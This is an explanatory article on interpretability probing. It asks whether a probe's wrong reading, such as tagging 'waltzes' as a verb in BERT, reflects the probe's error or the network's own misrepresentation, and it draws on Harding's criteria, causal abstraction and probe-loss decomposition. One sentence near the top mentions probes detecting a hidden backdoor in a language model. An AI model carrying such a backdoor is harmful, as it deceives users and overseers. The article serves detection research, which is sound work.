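# Telling a probe's reading error from a neural network's own misrepresentation

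## Probes, wrong readings and where the error can sit

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a verdict on the sentence's grammar, through many intermediate calculations. These calculations produce long lists of numbers that nobody designed for people to read. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from these numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Probes came into wide use around 2016 to find out what information a network holds at each stage of its processing, and researchers now also use them in safety work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes simple probes that detected a hidden backdoor in a language model, even though the examples used to train them contained neither the backdoor's trigger nor the harmful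 behaviour.

A wrong reading is a probe output that differs from the true property of the input. The output alone doesn't show whether the probe misread the network's internal state or accurately read a state that misrepresents the input.

### Activations, layers and positions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes one vector, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position. Each of these vectors is called an activation, or internal state. A six-token sentence in a twelve-layer network therefore has 72 activations.

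Each layer adds to what the previous layer left. Barez and colleagues write this as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ. The attention module, Attn_ℓ, brings in information from other positions. MLP_ℓ is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position on its own, and its input h′_ℓ is the sum of the two terms before it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer adds to this total, so material from early layers can persist into late ones whether or not any late layer uses it. Barez and colleagues call such material "leftover" information. Attention also mixes positions, so the activation at a word's position soon holds information about neighbouring words.

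### How researchers train and score a probe

Training a probe starts from a finished network. Researchers run the network on inputs whose property they already know, record the activation at a chosen layer and position, and pair each activation with its true label. They then fit the probe to these pairs and leave the network's own weights alone. The simplest probe is linear:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

W is a table of learned weights, b a set of learned offsets, and g a function that converts the scores into probabilities. Apart from that conversion, a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, plus the offsets. Researchers can make a probe more flexible by inserting one or more nonlinear layers, which raises its capacity, meaning the complexity of the mapping from activations to labels that it can learn.

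Fitting the probe means lowering its cross-entropy loss. For an input with a single true label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to that label. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, so confident errors add a lot to it.

Researchers score a probe on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to fit it, because a probe could do well on its training inputs by memorising them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, counts a probe as successful when its average loss on held-out inputs falls below a threshold. Many studies report accuracy instead. A good score shows that the property is decodable, meaning some probe can predict it from the activations.

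A probe's score can only be judged high or low by comparison with other scores. Belinkov (2021) makes this point in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, using a hypothetical score of 87.8. One common comparison is the score from always guessing the most frequent label. Another is the score of the same kind of probe on a randomised version of the network, and Belinkov reports that probes can decode a good deal even from random features. For an upper bound, some studies estimate human performance or train a dedicated model on the task. Belinkov adds that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as much as on the network and its training data, so no score describes the network alone.

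A probe's average accuracy can help answer general questions about a network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear probe on each layer of image-recognition networks and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. But a probe with 95% accuracy on held-out inputs is still wrong on one in twenty, and its average accuracy doesn't explain why it was wrong on a particular input.

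### A misjudged sentence

Harding gives the example of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A linear classifier takes the final-layer activation at the first token and outputs a verdict. If BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that the model treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

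The suggestion has some appeal, since "waltzes" is a verb in "she waltzes" and a sentence with "danced" and "waltzes" as two verbs side by side would be ungrammatical. Harding offers it as a hypothetical example to show that evaluating such an explanation requires an account of what it means for a network to represent a word as a verb, and does not claim that the explanation is true or even plausible.

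A natural next step is to train a part-of-speech probe on the activations and apply it at "waltzes". An output of "verb" would not be enough to confirm the explanation, nor would "noun" be enough to reject it.

### Four cases

The state that the rest of the network relies on may be right or wrong about the word, and the probe's output may independently match that state or differ from it. If "noun" and "verb" are the only labels, this gives four cases.

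| State the network relies on | Probe's output | Relation of probe to state | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: noun | Noun | Follows it | Correct reading; the grammar error has another cause |
| Right: noun | Verb | Departs from it | Wrong reading; the probe is at fault |
| Wrong: verb | Verb | Follows it | Wrong reading; the network misrepresents the word |
| Wrong: verb | Noun | Departs from it | Correct reading that hides the network's misrepresentation |

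With more labels, a probe could also output "adjective" while the network relies on "verb" for a word that is neither, so the two would make different errors.

A weak or badly trained probe produces the misleading "verb" in the table. Imagine that the network encodes part of speech in two numbers, which have the same sign for nouns and opposite signs for verbs. A later nonlinear layer can use that code, but a linear probe cannot, because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates nouns from verbs. The probe would often misread correct states, including the one for "waltzes". For this reason, Barez and colleagues treat low probe accuracy as ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may not be expressive enough to extract it. A researcher who overlooks this ambiguity may try to fix a fault that the network does not have.

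The misleading "noun" is harder to notice because it is the correct label. The activation at "waltzes" probably still holds information about the word and its neighbours. A strong probe can combine those clues and arrive at "noun" by its own calculation, while the part of the activation that later layers use indicates "verb". *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions that leaked into a model's training data, summarises earlier work showing that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that one could compute from the input. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between a property that is computable from a representation and one that the representation encodes. The probe's correct answer here is therefore no evidence about the state behind the grammar error.

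### Where the fault can sit

The table attributes errors to the probe or the network, but both have several parts that can fail, and identifying each kind of failure requires different evidence.

A probe can mislead because it has too little capacity or too much, as the two misleading cases show. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that probe accuracy reflects the probe's capacity as well as the information in the representation, and that researchers disagree on the remedy. According to Belinkov, some favour simple probes, while others argue that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. Measures such as selectivity, which subtracts a probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels from its accuracy on the real ones, are meant to estimate how much of a score comes from the probe itself.

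A probe with suitable capacity can still end up with poor weights because the optimiser stopped early or there were too few examples. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* avoids the first problem by solving for its main linear decoder exactly, without an optimiser. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the fitting with different random seeds and data splits, which shows whether a reading depends on a particular seed or split. If five equally good probes disagree about "waltzes", that suggests the error is in the probes.

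A probe can fit well and still learn the wrong thing from its training data or labels. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the term "nuisance" for an attribute that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. In its example of restaurant reviews, a probe for opinions about the service may respond to opinions about the food. For "waltzes", the nuisance might be the ending, which the probe could have learned to detect if most words in "-es" in its training data were verbs. Wrong labels cause similar errors, since a probe fits whatever labels it is given.

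Layer and position matter because a network works a property out gradually and may store it somewhere unexpected. In Harding's set-up the verdict comes from the first token's final activation, but the researcher is interested in "waltzes", a word in the middle of the sentence. Anything the network works out there affects the verdict only if it reaches the first position. A probe at an early layer may run before the network has resolved the ambiguity, and one at a late layer may run after the useful information has moved elsewhere. *Excess Separability* notes that a negative result with a linear probe applies only to the chosen extraction point. A probe trained on one layer can also do worse than chance on another. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), probes from early layers misread late-layer activations of contradictions as entailments.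 A nonlinear probe was wrong about 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Inside the network, the fault may lie in how the earlier layers encode the input. In a revised version of *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding separates two ways an incorrect state can arise. Something may go wrong in the layers that produce it, or those layers may work as usual on inputs that have shifted, as when a network whose training text used "waltzes" mostly as a verb is given it as a noun. Philosophers disagree about whether the shifted-input case counts as misrepresentation. In practice, both cases give the later layers a state that makes them process the noun as a verb.

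The last place the error can sit is in the network's later use of a correct state. The probe's reading is then right and the network's output is wrong, a pattern that several 2026 studies report. The clearest instance is *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), which looked only at trials on which the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct candidate 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested models that had to pick the right obligation from those in the prompt. On the trials that the models got wrong, linear probes beat the one-in-eight baseline by about 20 percentage points across fourteen models. Results varied widely between models, though, and the median model's probe found the right obligation on only 29% of the wrong trials. On the others, the state may have been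 wrong too, or merely hard for a linear probe to decode.

*Attention Deficits* describes its result as "present but not used". This could mean that the network normally uses the information but failed to on these trials, or that it never uses it, in which case the state it does rely on could be wrong. Probe accuracy is consistent with both. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) has firmer evidence that the loss came late, because that evidence doesn't depend on a probe, which might have computed the verdict itself. Its model answered YES to every question about validity and so scored exactly 50%. Yet the gap between the model's raw scores for YES and NO ranked the items by validity at 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correct verdict had reached the output scores, and the model lost it in the final step from scores to answer.

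### When there was nothing to misread

Sometimes the activations don't represent the property at all. BERT might judge grammar without distinguishing nouns from verbs, or without doing so at the layer being probed. A part-of-speech probe would still label "waltzes", possibly wrongly, because a classifier has to output something. But there would be no noun-or-verb state for the probe to misread or the network to get wrong. Harding distinguishes this from misrepresentation, in which the activations carry information about the property across inputs but are misleading for the input in question. Belinkov attributes the risk to the method, because researchers must choose a property before they can probe for it, and they may choose one the network doesn't use.

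The state may also carry a neighbouring property instead of the one in the probe's label. Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* illustrates it with a neural state that correlates tightly with pictures of the actress Halle Berry but also occurs when the system sees an impersonator. One may call the second case a mistake about who is in the picture, or hold that the state means "Halle Berry or an impersonator" and was right both times. The correlations are the same on either description. For "waltzes", the state might track whether a word form can serve as a verb, which matches "is a verb here" on many words and differs from it on exactly the ambiguous ones. A probe labelled "verb" would then give a wrong reading even though the state was accurate about the property it did carry, and the error would lie in the researcher's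 label.

### Why the attribution matters

The location of the error determines what to repair. If the probe is wrong, it may need more suitable training data, another layer or a different capacity, but the network can stay as it is. If the encoding is wrong, only a change to the network will help, through further training or edits to its internal states. If the network has a correct state but fails to use it, a much smaller change may be enough. For example, when a model answers YES to everything but its scores separate the cases well, a new cut-off between YES and NO is an obvious thing to try before retraining.

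The most damaging mistake is to repair the probe when the network was wrong. Researchers can add capacity to the probe until it outputs the correct label, "noun", and its held-out score may even rise. But BERT would still reject the sentence, and the researchers would have lost the one reading that could help explain why.

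## What would make the error the network's own

A researcher who blames BERT rather than the probe for a wrong reading at "waltzes" needs a standard by which BERT's state could be wrong, and decodability does not supply one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the wearer's internal states depend on the object's position just as closely as anyone else's. A probe trained on those states, with true positions as labels, would learn the flip and read every position correctly.

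The wearer's mistake shows up only in what the arm does with the state. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish a state that carries information from one whose information the system uses. An account of the network's own errors has to include use, because carrying information is not enough to make a state mistaken.

### Three criteria for representing a property

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as part of speech, in a given task if it meets three criteria:

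- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation in the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of its input.

The pattern is the whole collection of activations at the chosen place in the network, across the task's inputs. Harding argues that a single activation carries no information on its own, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. The information criterion therefore holds when researchers can find a successful probe for the pattern. The more certain the probe's output, the more information an activation carries relative to that probe. It carries the least when the output is split evenly between "noun" and "verb". A confident "verb" at "waltzes" is as informative in this sense as a confident "noun", so a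 state can be informative and wrong.

The information criterion rules out the case where BERT has no part-of-speech state to get wrong. An actual misrepresentation also requires the later layers to use this particular activation as indicating a false label.

Harding tests whether a network uses information by partly erasing it. The researcher edits the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, leaves other properties alone, and checks whether the network's output gets worse. If BERT rejects the "waltzes" sentence because its state marks a verb, erasing that mark would probably improve its judgment, so the definition, applied to this sentence alone, would count the information as unused. Sentences that BERT judges correctly are a fairer test of whether it uses part of speech.

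### The correct intervention

To find out whether one activation misrepresents a property, Harding defines a "correct" intervention, meaning an edit that corrects the state. The test runs as follows:

1. Train several successful probes for the property, choosing probes that are plausible stand-ins for the way the later layers read the activation.
2. Edit the activation so that every one of these probes moves towards the true label.
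3. Check that probes for other properties give about the same outputs as before.
4. Run the later layers on the edited activation and see whether the network's output improves, by the task's own measure.

The activation misrepresents the property if the output improves. In symbols, step 2 requires, for every stand-in g,

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

Here h is the activation, a(h) is the edited activation, p is the true label distribution and g(h) is the probe's output. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When p puts all its probability on "noun", the divergence equals the probe's cross-entropy loss. Step 3 requires that, for every other probe, the divergence between its outputs before and after the edit be close to zero.

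Harding describes this test for "waltzes" but does not report running it, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate a positive result.

| Quantity | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A: probability that "waltzes" is a noun | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Probe B: probability that "waltzes" is a noun | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probe C: probability that "waltzes" is a noun | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Other property: probability that "danced" is a verb | 0.97 | 0.96 |
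| Other property: probability that the sentence is in the past tense | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| BERT: probability that the sentence is grammatical | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Probe A's divergence from the truth falls from about 2.30 to 0.36, and the other two part-of-speech probes also move closer to the truth. The two remaining probes barely change, with divergences of about 0.001. BERT now classifies the sentence as acceptable, so the original state misrepresented "waltzes". If BERT's probability had stayed at 0.20, the explanation would have failed for this activation, and the researcher would have had to try other layers and positions.

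Step 3 matters because one activation carries information about many properties at once. Suppose the edit had also weakened the information that "danced" is a verb. BERT might then accept the sentence because it treated "waltzes" as the only verb, as in "John waltzes across the room". The output would improve even though BERT still represented "waltzes" as the wrong part of speech.

No edit can hold every other property fixed. As a noun "waltzes" is plural, and as a verb it is singular, so any edit that corrects its part of speech should also change its grammatical number. Harding asks only that the other properties stay roughly stable, and suggests comparing the side effects with those of random edits of the same size. The researcher also has to choose which properties to check. Because probes take little compute to train, Harding recommends a long list that includes every property in a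 plausible explanation of the network's behaviour.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates the misrepresentation criterion as a weaker test than this one, based on causing an error. Researchers copy information about a property from one input's activation into the activation of an input that lacks the property, then check whether the network becomes more likely to mistake the second input for one that has it. Success would show that BERT's part-of-speech state can be wrong, but not that it was wrong when BERT read "John danced waltzes across the room".

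### Why the test needs many probes

Researchers can follow every multiplication in the later layers without knowing how those calculations read a word's part of speech. The layers process many properties together, rather than containing a separate probe whose output researchers could change directly. No single probe is likely to match the way the layers read any one property.

Harding therefore uses a set of probes as proxies for the later layers, and requires the edit to change the output of every probe. An edit that changed only one probe's output might miss the feature of the activation that the later layers use. BERT's output would then stay the same, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the state had been right.

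The set can't include every probe, because a flexible enough probe can compute the answer itself. Harding admits only successful probes, because the test assumes that the later layers can handle the property successfully. The probes should also fit the design of the later layers. If those layers are linear, the probes should be linear too. If a probe is nonlinear, its hidden layer should be a plausible size given the later layers. Among equally successful probes, the set should keep the least complex.

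Harding leaves open exactly which probes belong to the set and suggests approximating it. Researchers can train many qualifying probes and treat them as a sample, much as cross-validation uses a few splits of the data to represent all possible splits. They can also judge an edit by its effect on the next layer's provisional prediction instead of the final output. Only one layer then separates the activation from the result, which leaves fewer plausible ways to read the activation. How reliably such edits work is a separate question that requires experiments.

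In Harding's account, probes also serve to locate information. Probes with limited capacity often succeed only in a run of neighbouring layers. The information is easiest to extract from those layers, so they are the natural place to look for a representation.

A probe that locates information well may be a poor proxy for how the network uses it. For example, a simple linear probe might correctly identify layer 7 as the place to look, while later layers use that layer's output nonlinearly. The probe's "verb" label for "waltzes" would then be weak evidence about how BERT treated the word. Many published probes were built to locate information, and we need to check that they read a layer as the network does before counting their individual errors as evidence about the network.

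### When the label is wrong

The correct intervention assumes that the researcher has named the right property, and the disjunction problem puts that assumption in doubt. The best-known version of the problem is from the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1984. In a common example, a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog also occurs when they see a fox in poor light. The state may mean "dog", which makes it wrong about the fox, or it may mean "dog or fox", which makes it correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers have no agreed solution.

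BERT's state at "waltzes" could be described as representing "verb" or "possible verb", meaning a word whose form can serve as a verb. The network is in error if the first description is right. If the second is right, only the probe's label is wrong, and renaming the property fixes this without changing the weights of the probe or the network.

Whether a result counts as misrepresentation on Harding's test can depend on which properties the researcher chooses to hold fixed. If the state tracks only "possible verb", probes for "verb" and "possible verb" will have learned nearly the same thing, so no edit can change one probe's reading without changing the other's. If the researcher holds "possible verb" fixed, no edit counts as a correct intervention, and Harding accepts that in such cases it may be indeterminate which of two correlated properties the pattern represents. If the researcher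 leaves "possible verb" out, an edit that changes both readings counts as correct, BERT accepts the sentence, and the result counts as misrepresentation.

One reply is that a state's content depends only on what causes it under normal conditions, such as dogs seen in daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of Fodor's objections. The state might mean "dog under normal conditions", and even if it means "dog" in daylight, we would still need to explain why it keeps that meaning in the dark. For BERT, normal conditions might be unambiguous words such as "kitchen" and "arrive". A state that marks "arrive" but not "kitchen" could equally mean "verb" or "possible verb". Only ambiguous words can distinguish these two meanings, but they don't count as normal conditions here.

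Another reply appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the same reasoning to networks, so that a state represents whatever training optimised it to track, even when it misfires. Finding out what a state represents then means studying the training process as well as the finished network. But BERT learned largely by predicting hidden words, and a mark for possible verbs would help with that too, so training might not favour one description over the other.

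Sober, Shapiro and Roche argue in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that error is easy to allow for, because if a belief's content only has to correlate positively with the belief, the belief can sometimes occur when its content is false. However, "dog" and "dog or fox" can both correlate positively with the same belief, so they look for circumstances in which natural selection would favour the narrower content. Roche and Sober add in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory must also settle how far out in the world the content lies, such as whether a state is about the dog or about its image on the retina. The corresponding question for BERT is whether the state is about verbs or about a cue to verbs, such as the ending "-es".

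A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* offers a more practical test, based on what the observer expects to see next. In the comment's example, an observer's "horse" state occurs when the observer sees a cow at night. The state is a mistake if the observer confidently expects to see a horse when the light comes on. If the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" describes the state accurately.

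Researchers could look for the same difference in BERT. If BERT rejects the "waltzes" sentence as firmly as "John danced arrives across the room", the later layers are treating the mark as "verb". If BERT is less certain, or uses further cues in the sentence, "possible verb" is the better description. Even if the rejection is firm, a defender of "possible verb" can say that the state was right and the later layers were wrong to treat it as "verb". An improved output after the correct intervention would also fit that explanation.

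### Whether representing requires the possibility of error

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third criterion and gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in conditions. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. None of these conditions requires the state to be able to misrepresent the feature.

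Yetman's argument uses a map of Toronto. A traveller who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost every time, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly. The map's accuracy therefore does not settle whether the traveller succeeds, because success also depends on how the traveller uses the map. Yetman concludes that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and should not be part of the definition of representation.

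The upside-down map has a counterpart in BERT. Suppose the state at "waltzes" correctly marks a noun, but the later layers treat that mark as if it meant "verb". Harding's test handles this case. The proxies already read "noun", so there is almost nothing to correct, and pushing the state further towards "noun" should not help. Editing it towards "verb" would improve the verdict, which would point to a fault in the later layers.

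Harding's definition has more trouble with the highway map. If the state at "waltzes" wrongly marks a verb, but BERT's task is to judge whether a review is favourable, correcting the mark would not improve the output because part of speech makes no difference to the answer. The state would therefore not count as a misrepresentation for that task, though the same activation would for the grammar task. A probe could therefore accurately read a false mark that the definition does not count as the network's error. Yetman objects more generally to tying representation to a task, since a map of Toronto helps explain trips between any two points in the city.

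The objection still allows for errors by the network. Yetman's highway map is wrong about most of Toronto and is still a map. The dispute is over whether the capacity for error is part of what makes something a representation. A researcher can side with Yetman and still ask whether BERT's state is accurate at "waltzes". The four conditions could establish that BERT represents part of speech at some layer, but the researcher would still need a probe or an edit to find which part of speech the state represents for this word.

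### Misrepresentation as a near miss

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) approach error by comparing the network with an algorithm. One of their examples is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm computes one intermediate value for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then answers yes if the two values are the same.

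A network implements the algorithm if its activations can be translated into the algorithm's values so that interventions on the two agree. For instance, a researcher might edit the part of the activation that corresponds to the second value, changing it from "match" to "no match". The network should then give the answer that the algorithm gives after the same change. Formally,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

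L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an edit to the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Run gives the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every edit that the translation covers.

Suppose a network follows the algorithm almost perfectly, but one mismatched pair puts it in the state it normally has for matching pairs, and it answers wrongly. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as matching, but a second algorithm, identical except for an exception covering that pair, describes the network exactly, and the network does not depart from it. This is the disjunction problem again, since the state's content could be "matching, or this particular pair".

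Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prefer one algorithm over another that may be more accurate. One possible reason they suggest for this preference is that the wider system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, so that the simpler algorithm becomes an ideal that the network moves towards. Another is that simpler algorithms may predict more. Further training on grammar judgements would be one source of correction for BERT, but a network with fixed weights gets none.

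The prediction argument gives researchers something to test. One candidate algorithm tags each word with its part of speech and then checks whether the tags fit together, but it fails to predict BERT's behaviour on one sentence. A second adds an exception for "waltzes", which fixes that failure but predicts nothing about other sentences. A third treats every word that can be a verb as a verb. It predicts trouble with "She wrote plans on the wall" and "They sang covers in the park" but not with "John danced minuets across the room", since "minuets" is hardly ever a verb.

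If BERT accepts all three sentences, the tagging algorithm with a single lapse is the better description, and BERT misrepresented "waltzes". If it rejects the first two and accepts the third, the "possible verb" algorithm is equally short and fits better, so the probe had the wrong label. The researcher has to test a group of related sentences because the original sentence fits all three algorithms if a lapse is allowed.

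This account also lets the researcher check the probe, because it uses interventions, rather than the labels the probe was trained on, to determine how activations translate into the algorithm's values. If the probe reads "verb" at "waltzes" but a well-supported translation gives "noun", the probe misread the state.

The translation needs limits. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues showing that, if any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task and meets some mild conditions implements every algorithm for it. One algorithm might tag "waltzes" as a verb and reject the sentence for having two verbs. Another might tag it correctly as a noun and reject the sentence anyway. Both give BERT's verdict, so some translation could support either, even though the first puts the error in the state and the second puts it in the later layers.

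Sutter and colleagues found these unrestricted translations very hard to learn in practice, even with multi-layer networks. Geiger and colleagues still count such a translation as an implementation, but argue that it explains little unless it also predicts what the system does with new inputs. In the matching task, rotating the activation space was enough to reveal the algorithm in a trained network. A researcher who found a translation that simple for BERT, and confirmed it on sentences not used to find it, would have much better grounds for attributing the error to the state at "waltzes".

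## How a probe's loss divides between the probe and the state

Every probing study already measures the probe's loss on held-out data, so using it takes less work than editing the network or searching for an algorithm that it implements. The loss rises when the probe reads the activations badly or when the activations contain too little information about the property. In information theory, the loss is exactly the sum of a part from each cause, but a researcher cannot observe the two parts separately.

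### The two parts of the loss

Let Z be the property, such as part of speech, and h the activation. If several inputs produce the same activation, p(z | h) is the proportion of them whose true label is z. The probe's output, q(z | h), is an estimate of that proportion. The expected loss is the average of −log q(Z | h) over inputs. Adding and subtracting log p(Z | h) inside the average gives

E[−log q(Z | h)] = E[−log p(Z | h)] + E[log p(Z | h) − log q(Z | h)]

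Both averages on the right are standard quantities:

loss = H(Z | h) + E[D(p(· | h) ‖ q(· | h))]

H(Z | h) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known. It doesn't contain q, so it is the same for every probe and is the state's share of the loss. D, the probe's share, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, here between the true proportions and the probe's output. It is zero only if the probe matches the true proportions.

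A researcher can estimate the sum from held-out data but can't calculate either part without p, which is unknown. Because the divergence is never negative, the loss is an upper bound on the state's share, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Harding's information criterion relies on this bound, since a low loss guarantees high mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the activation.

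If one probe loses 0.5 bits and another loses 0.2 bits on the same activations, the state's share is at most 0.2 bits, so at least 0.3 bits of the first probe's loss came from the probe itself. Comparing probes cannot set a minimum for the state's share, because an untried probe might lose even less.

### Two worked examples

Losses in the examples below are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so a probe that gives the true label a probability of one half loses 1 bit.

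In the two-number code from the first section, the numbers have the same sign for nouns and opposite signs for verbs. If each number is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two fair bits. The state determines the label, so H(Z | h) = 0.

Neither number alone is correlated with the label, and nouns and verbs are equally common, so the gradient of a linear probe's loss is zero when its weights and offset are all zero. The loss is convex in the weights and offset, so this point is the global minimum. The best linear probe therefore outputs one half for every input, and its loss is 1 bit, all of it due to the probe.

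A nonlinear probe with just two hidden units can add the two numbers, take the absolute value and subtract 1, which gives +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. If the probe multiplies the result by 5 before converting it to a probability, its loss is about 0.01 bits, and a larger multiplier brings the loss closer to zero.

Now suppose the state is a single number that stores the label, but with the wrong sign in a random 10% of cases. The best possible probe gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever label the number indicates. Its loss is

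−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

No probe of any capacity can do better, because the number is all there is to read. A probe that gives the stored label a probability of 0.99 does worse, losing about 0.68 bits, of which 0.21 come from its overconfidence.

A small change to this state shifts the source of the loss from the state to the probe without changing the loss itself. If the state also contains a second number that is −1 whenever the first has the wrong sign and +1 otherwise, multiplying the two recovers every label, so H(Z | h) falls to zero. If the two labels are equally common, the best linear probe still uses only the first number, so its loss remains 0.47 bits and its accuracy 90%.

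| State | Probe | State's share (bits) | Probe's share (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | Best linear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | Small nonlinear | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Label, 10% flipped | Best possible | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Label, 10% flipped | Overconfident | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Label, 10% flipped, plus a mark on the flipped cases | Best linear | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

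The last row also shows that the state's share of the loss is not the same as misrepresentation. If the network's later layers read only the first number, they will treat one noun in ten as a verb. By the standard of the previous section, the network then misrepresents those words, although its state contains everything needed to label them correctly.

Something like the XOR case occurs in real models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using activations from just before the answer began. For one model at a high reasoning setting, a linear probe scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of successes above failures. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units scored 0.76, so the activations contained information that the linear probe missed. The remaining gap between 0.76 and 1 could be due to the state, the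 larger probe or both.

### When the state contains everything

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded from the bound that researchers probing to estimate how much information a state holds should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. On this view there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

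The same paper gives an argument that makes the estimate much less interesting. It runs as follows:

1. Assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same activation. Sentences are countable and the space of vectors is not, so an exact coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely.
2. Each sentence then has its own sequence of activations, and in principle one could work backwards from the activations to the sentence.
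3. By the data-processing inequality, a calculation cannot add information about the property. BERT's activations therefore contain no more information than the sentence.
4. Working backwards is also a calculation, so the sentence contains no more information than the activations. The two amounts are equal.

The argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and its first step was an assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of that step for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current text generators. Under standard conditions on initialisation and training, different prompts give different last-token activations with probability one. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with matching activations. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads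 text in both directions.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text itself. Their algorithm goes through the prompt one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until the network produces the observed activation. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error. They conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

That conclusion holds for a decoder with unlimited computation. But the algorithm works by repeatedly running a copy of the network, which no later layer can do, so the later layers might still be unable to use what it recovers.

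If the state is lossless, H(Z | h) equals the uncertainty that remains after reading the sentence. A grammarian who reads "John danced waltzes across the room" has no doubt that "waltzes" is a noun, so for such words the state's share of the loss is zero and all of the loss comes from the probe. This holds whether BERT worked out the part of speech, got it wrong or merely passed the words along. Total information therefore cannot distinguish a state that represents a property from one that only preserves the input. The second worked example, in which the state has lost the label, applies only if part of the network discards information or the probe sees only part of the activation.

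### Control functions and the terms they hide

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a comparison to put the raw estimate in context. A control function, c, is any function of the activation, usually one that removes something. Their main examples replace the activation with a fixed vector for the word, which is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

G = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)) = H(Z | c(h)) − H(Z | h)

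For part of speech, the gain measures what the context adds to the word alone, which matters for an ambiguous word such as "waltzes". The gain can't be negative, because a function of the activation contains no more information than the activation. If the state is lossless, the true gain is how much a sentence reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a property of the language, not of BERT.

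In practice, researchers estimate the gain by subtracting one probe's loss from another's, and each loss includes a divergence. Pimentel and colleagues did this in eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT's activations with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. In English, uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits with no input, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so the estimated gain from BERT over fastText was 0.16 bits. In six of the languages, the estimated gain was zero or slightly negative.

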